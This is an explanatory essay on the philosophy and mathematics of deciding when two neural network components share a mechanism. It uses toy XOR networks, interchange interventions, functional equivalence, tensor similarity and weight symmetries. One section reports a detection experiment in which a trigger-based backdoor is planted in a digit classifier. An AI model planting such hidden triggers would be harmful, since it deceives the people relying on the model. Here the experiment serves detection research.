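# Whether two neural network components can implement the same mechanism independently of a chosen criterion

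## What it means to call two components the same mechanism

A neural network is made of many simple arithmetic units that together turn input numbers into an answer. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable settings called weights. A training program sets the weights, so the people who build a network can read every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a trained network responsible for some behaviour, then try to describe the procedure those parts carry out in terms a person can follow.

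Researchers often claim that a mechanism in one network also occurs in another. For example, one well-studied task is to complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier findings that two sizes of the language model GPT-2 handle this task in the same way, while the Pythia models share a different way. Such claims are useful because a small network is much easier to study than a large one, and the results would carry over if the two shared a mechanism. What makes the claims true is less clear, since two networks that do the same task with different weights are alike in some respects and different in others. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, hold that the field cannot do its work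 without verifying that two parts implement the same computation, but they concede that philosophers debate how to define a suitable measure. The debate is about whether "these two are the same mechanism" can be true or false as it stands, or only after someone has settled a standard of sameness.

### Components, circuits and mechanisms

A component is any part of a network that someone singles out for study. It can be a single unit (a neuron), a layer of units, an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information from one word position to another), a direction in the space of the units' values, or a group of these. Researchers draw a network as a graph, with units as points and connections as lines. A circuit is a piece of that graph that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated accuracy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measure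 this accuracy by running the circuit with the rest of the network removed and calculating the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. They call this share the circuit error, and a circuit with an error of zero is perfect.

The word "circuit" refers to a piece of wiring, while "mechanism" also covers what the pieces do. "Mechanism" became a technical term in the philosophy of science through case studies of biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers disagree about most of the details but broadly accept a minimal definition, on which a mechanism is a set of parts that together account for some phenomenon through what they do and how they interact. On this definition, every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and whether a part belongs to it depends on whether the part matters to that phenomenon.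 One attention head can therefore belong to a mechanism for completing names and also to a mechanism for closing brackets. Anyone who asks whether two components implement the same mechanism has already picked a behaviour, at least tacitly.

Researchers test which components matter by intervening on them. Ablation disables a component, usually by fixing its value at zero or an average, to see how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input and records the component's value, then runs the network on a base input, substitutes the recorded value, and lets everything downstream recompute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this operation formally. Part of its appeal is that the inserted value is one the network itself produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this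 restriction may be more natural for neural networks than allowing any value.

### Three networks for one function

Very small networks can show how these operations work and why sameness is hard to pin down. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each of the three networks below computes XOR with two hidden units, h1 and h2, between the input and the output. Every unit is a threshold unit, whose value is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

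| | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | [a + b ≥ 1] | [a + b ≥ 2] | [h1 − h2 ≥ 1] |
| Network 2 | [a − b ≥ 1] | [b − a ≥ 1] | [h1 + h2 ≥ 1] |
| Network 3 | [2a + 2b ≥ 4] | [2a + 2b ≥ 2] | [h2 − h1 ≥ 1] |

In words, Network 1 checks that at least one bit is on and that not both are. Network 2 checks whether a is on without b, or b without a. Network 3 is Network 1 with its hidden units in the opposite order and with the input weights and thresholds doubled, and doubling both sides of an inequality changes nothing about when it holds. The hidden values on the four possible inputs are these:

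| Input (a, b) | Network 1: h1, h2 | Network 2: h1, h2 | Network 3: h1, h2 | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The three networks above have no redundant hidden units, since removing either one from any of them makes XOR fail. Trained networks are more complicated, even when they are tiny. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and found 85 different perfect circuits in it.

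Ablating h2 by fixing it at 0 makes Network 1 answer 1 whenever at least one bit is on, which is wrong only on (1, 1). The same ablation makes Network 2 answer 1 only when a is on and b is off, which is wrong only on (0, 1). The circuit error is one quarter in both cases, so the score alone does not distinguish the two networks, but the inputs on which they fail do.

With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, replacing h2 with its source value changes the answer only in Network 2. In Network 1, h2 is 0 on both inputs, so the output unit still computes [1 − 0 ≥ 1] and the answer stays 1. In Network 2, h2 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source. After the swap both hidden units are 0, so the output unit computes [0 + 0 ≥ 1] and the answer drops to 0. As the table shows, Network 1 has identical hidden values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so nothing past its hidden layer depends on which of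 the two bits was on. Network 2 has different hidden values on the two inputs, and only its output unit maps them to the same value.

The result of one swap could be a fluke of the chosen inputs, but there are only twelve ways to pick a base and a different source, so it is easy to check them all. When h2 is replaced, Networks 1 and 2 give different answers on six of the twelve. The numbering of the units doesn't explain this, because comparing either hidden unit of Network 1 with either hidden unit of Network 2 gives six disagreements. When h1 of Network 3 is compared with h2 of Network 1, the two networks agree on every swap. When h2 is compared with h2, they disagree on ten of the twelve, so comparing only units with the same number makes Network 3 look further from Network 1 than Network 2 is.

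Some of these swaps produce combinations of values that no input produces, even though each value occurs separately in normal runs. With (0, 0) as base and (1, 1) as source, Network 1 ends up with h1 at 0 and h2 at 1, which would mean that both bits are on and that neither is. People can already disagree about whether such a state should count as evidence about how the network works.

### One thing or one type

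"Same" has two senses that are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity distinguishes numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is sharing properties. A related distinction is between types and tokens. Liebesman introduces it in *Types and Tokens* with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" It is correct to say that the note has four words, counting every inscription (the tokens), and also correct to say that it has two, counting "remember" and "homework" once each (the types).

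Two networks with separately stored weights share no units, so a component of one is never numerically identical to a component of the other, even if the networks are copies of the same file. A claim that the same mechanism occurs in both must therefore mean that each contains a token of the same type of mechanism.

Distinguishing tokens from types removes one confusion, but it doesn't settle whether two components are the same type of mechanism, because any token belongs to many types at once. Two Honda Civics of different colours are the same type of car by model but different types by colour. Saying that two things are "of the same type" is therefore uninformative unless we know which way of sorting them is meant. Context usually makes this clear for cars but often doesn't for mechanisms, and people may have several ways of sorting them in mind without noticing.

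To make progress here, it is enough to ask which relation must hold between components for them to count as having the same mechanism, without deciding what types are or whether they exist as abstract objects. Gottlob Frege showed how to work this way in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He takes the statement that line a is parallel to line b and restates it as an identity: the direction of a is the same as the direction of b. This introduces the notion of direction using parallelism, a relation that was already available.

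A rule of this kind is an identity criterion. Williamson (1991), in *Fregean directions*, points out that "What is the criterion of identity for directions?" can mean either "When do lines have the same direction?" or "When are directions identical?" The answer "when they are parallel" fits only the first question, because parallelism is a relation between lines. Philosophers call this criterion two-level because it uses a relation between things of one sort, lines, to settle the identity of things of another sort, directions. *Identity Criteria* contrasts it with the one-level criterion for sets, on which sets are identical exactly when they have the same members. A criterion for mechanisms would also be two-level. It would state a relation that holds between components exactly when they have the same mechanism, as parallelism holds between lines exactly when they have the same direction.

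Yablo (2008) thinks Frege's passage borders on incoherent, because Frege treats the two sentences as having the same content and yet says that the restatement yields a new concept. A similar worry arises when someone defines "same mechanism" by a relation between components. The definition may only name that relation, rather than identify a sameness that was already there.

### Finer and coarser relations

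A relation can serve as an identity criterion only if it is an equivalence relation. This means that it holds between each thing and itself, that it holds from b to a whenever it holds from a to b, and that it holds between a and c whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c. An equivalence relation sorts things into classes that do not overlap, so each component has exactly one mechanism type.

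Parallelism is an equivalence relation if a line counts as parallel to itself, but being within one degree of parallel is not, because a chain of lines, each within a degree of the last, can turn through a right angle. The same problem affects any criterion for mechanisms that tolerates error. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define two models of a certain class as equivalent when one computes the other's function multiplied by a positive number. This is an equivalence relation because each model's function is itself times 1, the multiplier can be inverted to go from the second model back to the first, and the multipliers along a chain of models can be multiplied together. Their similarity score is the cosine of an angle and runs from −1 to 1. If a researcher called models "the same" at any score of 0.95 or more, A could match B and B could match C while A and C scored only about 0.8. Approximate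 sameness is still a usable idea, but it does not by itself sort mechanisms into types.

Equivalence relations also differ in how much they distinguish. One relation is finer than another if it splits up the other's classes and never joins things that the other keeps apart. For lines in a plane, "parallel or perpendicular" is an equivalence relation coarser than "parallel", and a city planner might use it to say that two streets belong to the same grid. Whether either relation holds between two lines doesn't depend on what anyone calls them. Among the XOR networks, "gives the same output on all four inputs" puts all three in one class, and "has exactly the same weights and thresholds, unit for unit" puts each in its own class. Relations that group Network 1 with Network 3 and leave out Network 2 lie between these two. Some pairs of relations can't be ordered this way. "Has the same number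 of units" is neither finer nor coarser than "gives the same outputs", since networks of the same size can compute different functions and networks of different sizes can compute the same one.

### The choices that make up a view

A usable criterion for whether two components are the same mechanism must specify the behaviour to be explained, the inputs to consider, the variables that describe what happens inside, the maps allowed between descriptions, and the tolerance for error. A view is a set of choices for all five. Changing any one of them can change the verdict, as the XOR networks illustrate.

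The comparison depends first on which behaviour is being explained. On (1, 1), Network 1 outputs 0 because h2 cancels h1, whereas Network 2 outputs 0 because neither unit fires. On (0, 0), this difference disappears, because no unit fires in either network.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Without (1, 1), h2 in Network 1 is 0 on all three remaining inputs and can be deleted without changing the output, while Network 2 still needs both of its hidden units. So h2 is part of Network 1's mechanism only if the inputs include (1, 1).

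The swaps above treated h1 and h2 as separate variables. One could instead treat the pair as a single variable and replace both values at once. Each network's output depends only on that pair, so after such a swap both networks always give the correct XOR of the source input. Networks 1 and 2 therefore never disagree, whereas they disagreed on six of the twelve separate swaps. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) makes a closely related choice explicit in what it calls an "implementation chart", a record of which parts of a system may change and which constraints stay in place. The paper compares two systems that add numbers in a cycle of length p (as hours add on a clock) and give identical predictions. One stores a separate answer for every pair of inputs, and the other reuses a single rule. The stored table allows p²(p − 1) independent changes to the predictions and the shared rule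 only p − 1, which for p = 5 is 100 against 4. Both counts depend on fixing the chart first. The choice of chart also matters for an image network that applies one small set of weights at every position in a picture. One may alter the set as a whole or treat its copies as separate parts, and these two charts describe different possible changes to the same network.

Whether Network 3 matches Network 1 depends on which maps are permitted. The two agree on every swap if the hidden units are allowed to change places, but there are ten disagreements if they are not. For larger networks, the question is which alignment maps to allow, meaning which ways of translating a network's internal states into the variables of a simpler description.

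Setting the tolerance involves more than choosing a cutoff. Requiring agreement on every swap distinguishes Network 1 from Network 2, but requiring it on only half does not. Half is far too lenient for a network with four inputs, though some cutoff below perfect agreement is unavoidable in a large model. To measure how closely one causal model approximates another, Geiger and colleagues also need a measure of distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the distances into one number, all before setting a cutoff.

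The formal literature builds most of these choices into its definitions. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a simpler causal model offered as the algorithm a circuit carries out. They define it relative to a set of inputs, a set of variables and a bound on the error, and they define its implementations relative to a class of permitted alignments. They also work out the two extremes. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one alignment is permitted, exactly one setting of the weights implements it, so no other network can share it. If the interpretation is a single box from input to output and every alignment is permitted, every circuit with the right behaviour implements it, so having the same interpretation just means having the same behaviour. Most of the interesting claims about shared mechanisms fall between these extremes, at a point someone has to choose.

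### Three positions on whether there is a fact

One criterion might still track what "same mechanism" really means, as atomic number tracks what it is to be gold, and most views might be wrong. If this privileged-criterion thesis is true, two components can share a mechanism before anyone has chosen a criterion, and part of the work of interpretability is to discover the right one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) has a similar aim. It defines two internal states of a physical system as equivalent if they would respond in the same way to every admissible intervention, and it calls this definition "constitutively theory-independent". The paper is about consciousness and compares states of a single system, so a defender of the thesis would have to extend the idea to pairs of networks. The result would then depend heavily on which interventions count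 as admissible, because the verdict on Networks 1 and 2 depended on whether one may swap h2 alone or only the hidden pair as a whole.

The view-relative thesis holds that there is a fact about whether two components implement the same mechanism only once a view is in place. "Same mechanism" would then work like "to the left of", which is true or false of two trees only once the speaker's position is fixed. This is weaker than the philosopher Peter Geach's doctrine that identity itself is always relative to a kind. Sun and Toneva are close to the view-relative thesis. They reserve the word "interpretation" for something that depends on a chosen level of description, and argue that defining algorithms without such a level leads to pathological definitions of equivalence. Work on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, often states its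 claims in relative terms. For example, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) allows a researcher to call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only "relative to a particular alignment".

The most sceptical position, the no-fact thesis, holds that even when someone has fixed all five choices, there is no fact about whether two components share a mechanism, only facts about how well certain descriptions fit. This view draws on the long dispute over whether brains literally compute. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that however closely a computational description fits a mechanism, the fit does not show that the mechanism itself has computational properties. Applied to networks, this means that "at least one, but not both" is a good way for a person to summarise Network 1 but is not part of the network. The sceptic may add that many descriptions can fit the same circuit. In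 the small trained network of Méloux and colleagues, each perfect circuit had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, under criteria fixed in advance.

That figure does not establish the no-fact thesis by itself. Even if many readings fit one circuit, there can still be a definite answer to whether some permitted reading fits both circuits. But the multiplicity means that sharing a reading cannot be relied on to sort components into types. Component X might fit only reading A, component Y both A and B, and component Z only B. X then shares a reading with Y, and Y with Z, but X and Z share none, so the relation is not an equivalence relation. A defender of the view-relative thesis has to find a better relation, and the sceptic has to explain why none would work.

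No experiment on the XOR networks separates the three theses, because people who hold any of them accept the same table and the same swap results. They disagree about how to treat a researcher's report that Networks 1 and 3 have the same mechanism when the report doesn't specify a criterion. On the privileged-criterion thesis, the report may be true as it stands. On the view-relative thesis, it is incomplete. On the no-fact thesis, the researcher should withdraw it and publish the list of swaps instead.

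### Why relative does not mean subjective

Under the view-relative thesis, whether two components share a mechanism is a matter of fact once the criterion is fixed, not a matter of opinion, as people sometimes take the thesis to imply. The number of words in Liebesman's note depends on whether one counts types or tokens, but someone who counts tokens and answers "five" is wrong, whatever they think or prefer. Likewise, if the hidden units are treated as separate variables, any unit may stand in for any other, and all twelve swaps must agree, then Networks 1 and 2 implement different mechanisms.

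*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes relabelling a system from intervening on it. An observer can relabel a system, for example by renumbering the hidden units of Network 3, without changing how it runs. An intervention changes what the system does, and its effects, such as the drop from 1 to 0 in Network 2, do not depend on who is watching. Facts about these effects exist even where behaviour does not reveal them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a network of four noisy units with feedback loops, and a chain without loops that has the same relation between input and output at the moment of response. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output can distinguish the two, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

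People still have to choose the view, and their interests affect that choice. A researcher who wants to know whether a repair to Network 1 will carry over to Network 3 has reason to care about single units, while one who only wants to replace a whole layer has reason to treat the layer as one variable. But interests do not make every choice equally good. Geiger and colleagues recall an example from the philosophy of causation, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red and someone shows it a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the pecking wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target. The description is too specific for the effect it is supposed to explain. Similarly, a view that distinguishes Networks 1 and 3 because one has weights of 1 and the other weights of 2 draws a distinction that affects no output, with or without a swap.

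## Same inputs, same outputs

The simplest criterion compares only inputs and outputs. Two components are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs D if they give the same output for every input in D. This is an equivalence relation for any D, and it doesn't require choosing internal variables or alignment maps.

This criterion requires a choice of D, the set of inputs on which the networks are compared. Without h2, Network 1 computes OR ("at least one bit is on"), which matches XOR on every pair of bits except (1, 1). Whether this OR network computes the same function as the three XOR networks therefore depends on whether D includes (1, 1).

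Adding inputs to D can separate components that matched, but it can never make components that differed match. Threshold units accept any numbers, so we can also feed fractions to the XOR networks. On (0.6, 0.6), Network 1 gives 1 because the sum is at least 1 and below 2, while Network 2 gives 0 because the inputs are equal. Networks 1 and 3 agree on all real inputs. In this case, a large enough D separates the networks the same way the swaps did, without examining their internals.

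People also have to decide what counts as the same output. One standard is ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs to differ by less than a small number ε everywhere in a shared input space. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) also considers Top-1 equivalence, which requires only that both networks rank the same answer highest. Top-1 equivalence sorts networks into types as long as there are no ties, but ε-equivalence does not, because two networks can each be within ε of a third without being within ε of each other. For networks with feedback, it also matters when one reads the output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* proves that every recurrent network of the kind it studies has a loop-free counterpart with the same relation between input and output at any one chosen delay.

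### Which inputs count for a component

A component in the middle of a network receives only what the earlier parts send it. The output unit of Network 1 receives (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1) from the hidden units, but never (0, 1). A component that gives 1 when h1 and h2 differ, and 0 otherwise, matches the output unit on the three pairs that occur in normal runs, but on (0, 1) it gives 1 where the original gives 0. The two are functionally equivalent on the inputs the output unit receives in normal runs, but not on all pairs of bits.

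The argument for counting only inputs in use is that the disagreement on (0, 1) can't affect anything Network 1 does when it runs normally. But which inputs occur depends on the rest of the network and on the data, and both can change. If a researcher swaps a hidden value or moves the component into another network, the component may well receive (0, 1).

This matters in practice because researchers often replace a component with a simpler stand-in and study that instead. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of a layer that computes absolute values by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. The stand-in is trained to predict the layer's output from its input while keeping few units active. When a single data point made up 5% of the training data, the stand-in learned a unit specifically for recognising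 that point, which the original layer doesn't have. Such a stand-in can fit its training data well and still behave differently from the layer on other inputs. In preliminary experiments, Olah mostly removed the problem by also penalising differences between the derivatives of the layer and the stand-in. A derivative describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, so this amounts to adding the points immediately around each data point to D.

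*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a similar gap in trained models. Simplified versions behaved like the originals on data similar to the training set but matched them less closely on programming languages outside it. The simplified versions often understated how well the originals generalised.

Enlarging D does not always narrow the candidates to one. The post *how far can observation take us* describes an attempt to narrow down pieces of a tiny XOR network this way. Several pieces were perfect on the four binary inputs, so the researchers added noise and then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). In a network trained with almost no noise, one piece was more robust to noise and another did better far outside the range, so the tests did not single out one piece. The post concludes that any domain can be made larger.

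If two polynomials agree throughout some solid region of input space, however small, they agree everywhere. Their difference is a polynomial that is zero throughout that region, and such a polynomial has only zero coefficients. Two threshold or ReLU networks can agree throughout such a region and still differ elsewhere. Polynomial networks are therefore a good place to try the strictest form of functional equivalence, which requires the same outputs on all real inputs.

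### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a measure for such networks that is computed from the weights, without data. They say it should stay the same when the weights change but the function does not, and its distance from 1 should reflect how much the functions differ. It should also be computable layer by layer, since a deep network's polynomial is too large to write out.

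The basic case is a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit forms two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together, and each output is a weighted sum of these products. An extra input with the constant value 1 makes room for linear terms. Every output is then a quadratic polynomial. Let L and R hold the weights of the two sums and D the output weights (this D is a table of weights, unrelated to the set of inputs). The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in output k is

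Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ,

where h runs over the hidden units. The numbers Aₖᵢⱼ form a three-dimensional table, or tensor.

Combining the weights in this way removes several irrelevant differences. Renumbering the hidden units has no effect, because the sum runs over all of them, and neither does doubling a unit's weights in L and halving them in R. However, since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the total of the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) affects the output, and different layers may split that total differently. Symmetrisation removes this difference by replacing both entries with their average. Two layers then have the same table exactly when they compute the same polynomials.

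The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the tables' lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is 1 exactly when one table, and hence one function, is a positive multiple of the other. A component and a copy with doubled output therefore score 1. Ignoring the doubling is harmless if only the ranking of the outputs matters, but a later unit with a threshold of 1.5 would respond differently to outputs of 1 and 2.

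Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and the full table grows exponentially with the degree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building the table by working layer by layer. They calculate how much each first-layer unit in one network overlaps with each first-layer unit in the other, use those overlaps to calculate the overlaps in the second layer, and continue to the output.

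They also derive a second way of weighting the table entries, the Gaussian metric. With this weighting, the sum of products equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. For a single bilinear layer with one output, this average is the product of the two diagonal sums plus twice the plain sum of products. A data-free comparison that uses the Gaussian metric is therefore also a behavioural comparison over one very broad distribution of inputs.

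### What the measure detected

The experiments mostly compare a network with itself at different stages of training. In one, a single bilinear layer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Networks on this task typically memorise the training pairs first and only later find a rule that works for the rest. The similarity scores between checkpoints fell into three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution.

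The backdoor experiment is a harder test because the change in the function hardly shows in ordinary use. The team trained a network to read digits from photographs of house numbers, then put a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9", while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The team measured how visible the change was by taking the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracting the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

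| What they compared | Gap between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 alone | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the backdoor better than testing on clean images did, and it didn't require knowing the trigger. Someone who already knows the trigger does better by testing it directly, and singling out the digit 9 also requires some idea of where to look. The measure detects that the function has changed but doesn't identify the change as a backdoor.

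The language model in the third experiment had two attention layers and about 2.9 million parameters. The team compared 101 checkpoints from training on roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed distinct phases with sharp transitions. This is weaker evidence than the backdoor result because the team did not identify what changed in the model at those transitions.

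Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also checked how well the score predicts output similarity when the inputs are not Gaussian. They trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-highest, so many weights had no influence on the final answer. The score still counted those weights, which is correct if all inputs matter but a mistake if only the inputs in use matter.

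### Two polynomials for XOR

The polynomials a + b − 2ab and (a − b)² both compute XOR on bits, but on (2, 2) the first gives −4 and the second gives 0. They differ by a² + b² − a − b, which is zero only on the circle centered at (½, ½) that passes through all four pairs of bits.

Under standard Gaussian inputs, the average of the pair's product is 4 and the averages of their squares are 6 and 12, so the score is 4/√(6 × 12) = 4/√72, or about 0.47. The derivation of the Gaussian metric treats every input as a Gaussian variable and leaves out the coordinate that always equals 1. Treating that coordinate as a third Gaussian variable doesn't change the score for this pair, because the averages are still 4, 6 and 12. It would matter for a function that always outputs 1, whose average square is 1 if the constant stays fixed and 3 if it varies.

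Without the Gaussian weighting, the cosine is 2/√12, or about 0.58. If the inputs are the four pairs of bits, each equally likely, the normalised product is exactly 1. So the same two functions score 1, 0.58 or 0.47 depending on the inputs and the metric, and studying the polynomials further will not show which number is right.

### How much the algebra settles

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that their measure turns similarity into "a solved algebraic problem". This is a real achievement compared with the situation for ordinary networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in a given region makes two outputs differ by at least ε is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in the worst case. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification*, finding a violation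 of Top-1 equivalence is also NP-complete, so comparing only the top-ranked answers doesn't make the worst case easy.

The algebra avoids this difficulty by restricting the architecture. Most leading models contain non-polynomial operations, which the team names as the main limitation. They point out that multilinear models (the wider family that includes bilinear layers) can perform competitively, but that doesn't help anyone compare two existing models of the usual kind.

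Someone also still has to choose the metric. For a language model, much of a Gaussian input space doesn't correspond to any text that anyone would write. The definition allows other metrics, such as one based on the covariance of a dataset, but then the comparison depends on the data again.

In deeper networks, the choice of metric can change which functions count as identical. The one-to-one match between tables and polynomials requires averaging over every order of multiplication. The layer-by-layer score averages only within each layer, because averaging across the whole network would be intractable. Suppose one network computes x² and y² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes xy and then squares it. Both output x²y², so the Gaussian score, which depends only on the outputs, is 1. But x² and y² have no term in common with xy, so all the first-layer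 overlaps are 0 and the layer-by-layer score is 0. Two networks with a low layer-by-layer score may therefore still compute the same function, although a score of 1 does guarantee that their functions are positive multiples of each other.

Even networks that match perfectly may work differently. One bilinear layer can compute (a − b)² with a single hidden unit that squares a − b. Another can use three hidden units to compute a², ab and b², then add them with weights 1, −2 and 1. The tables are identical after symmetrisation, so the score is 1 under either metric, and testing more inputs cannot distinguish the layers. Deleting the ab unit from the second layer leaves a² + b², which equals 2 on (1, 1). No deletion in the first layer has this effect, because removing its only hidden unit makes the output 0 on every input.

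### When the function is all that matters

A defender of functional equivalence can reply that such differences often shouldn't count. If two components give the same output for every possible input, one can replace the other in any network without changing the network's output, even if someone intervenes on the rest of the network. An engineer who wants to replace a large component with one that uses less compute only needs to know whether their outputs always match, and any finer criterion would reject replacements that work.

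There is also evidence that circuits can differ in structure without differing in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must later predict D after A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation.

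They also used interchange interventions to check that internal values were interchangeable between the groups, so their case does not rest on outputs alone. A circuit's output also depends partly on how one isolates the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two people could test the same circuit in these two ways and disagree about what function it computes.

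The defender's reply is also weaker for anyone who wants to change a network rather than replace it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* covers 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers counted a group of hidden units as carrying this information if interchange interventions on the group changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer can get the right answer from any of the 30, but has to know which units to change in order to edit what a network remembers.

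## Same parts, wiring and weights

An engineer who wants to edit a network needs a criterion based on the network's internals. The strictest such criterion counts two components as having the same mechanism only if they have the same units, connected in the same way, with the same weights. It is an equivalence relation, and applying it doesn't require choosing a set of inputs or a tolerance.

A criterion that compared wiring but not weights would be far too coarse. All three XOR networks have the same wiring, with both inputs feeding both hidden units and both hidden units feeding the output. If the output unit of Network 1 is changed to [h1 + h2 ≥ 2], the wiring stays the same, but the network now outputs 1 only on (1, 1), so it computes AND.

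Requiring identical weights, by contrast, is too strict. Networks 1 and 3 differ in every weight, yet they agree on all real inputs, and also on all twelve swaps if their hidden units can be reordered. A usable structural criterion has to ignore such differences, so someone has to decide which changes to the weights are harmless.

### Weight symmetries

A natural rule is to ignore weight symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same on every possible input. For example, renumbering the units of a hidden layer is a symmetry of any ordinary layered network, provided each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

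Other symmetries depend on how a unit turns its weighted sum into a value. For a threshold unit, doubling the incoming weights and the threshold has no effect at all, as in Network 3. A ReLU unit passes positive sums on, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its value, and the outgoing weights have to be halved to compensate. For example, this ReLU network computes XOR on bits:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

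Replacing the second term with 0.2 · ReLU(10a + 10b − 10) leaves the output unchanged, although it makes the second hidden unit's value ten times as large. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this kind of rescaling fails for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. But because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights does leave the output unchanged.

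"Has the same weights up to symmetry" is still an equivalence relation, because every symmetry can be undone and applying two in a row gives another symmetry. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses this relation for ReLU networks and permits renumbering and positive rescaling. The corresponding relation for threshold networks groups Network 1 with Network 3 but not with Network 2, because no renumbering or positive rescaling turns the weights of a + b into those of a − b.

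### When the function fixes the weights

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, within one class of networks, two networks compute the same function only if they have the same weights up to symmetry. If this were true of all networks, any two that were functionally the same would also be structurally the same, and vice versa. Nobody would have to choose between the two criteria, which would support the privileged-criterion thesis.

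Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the result for networks with one input x, one output and one layer of h hidden tanh units. Such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ),

where unit i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. The network is reducible if some unit has an outgoing weight of zero, if some unit has an incoming weight of zero (so its value never changes), or if two units have the same incoming weight and bias, either exactly or with both signs reversed. In each case one unit is redundant. Sussmann showed that a network is irreducible exactly when no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. He also showed that two irreducible networks compute the same function on all real inputs exactly when renumbering units and flipping signs turns one into the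 other. A network with ten hidden units then has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of its weights, but they are all the same network in different notation.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to deeper tanh networks under conditions that almost all weight settings satisfy. For example, certain weights must not be zero, and certain ratios between weights must not be simple fractions.

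The theorem does not cover networks with redundant parts. If two hidden units both compute tanh(x) and their outgoing weights add up to 2, the function is 2 tanh(x) whether the weights are 1 and 1, 5 and −3, or 2 and 0. Deleting the first unit leaves tanh(x) in the first case, −3 tanh(x) in the second and zero in the third. The function fixes only the sum of the two weights, so it doesn't determine what either unit contributes. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent parameter settings of a reducible network without changing the function along the way. If half the hidden units would be enough to compute the function, the path needs at most seven segments.

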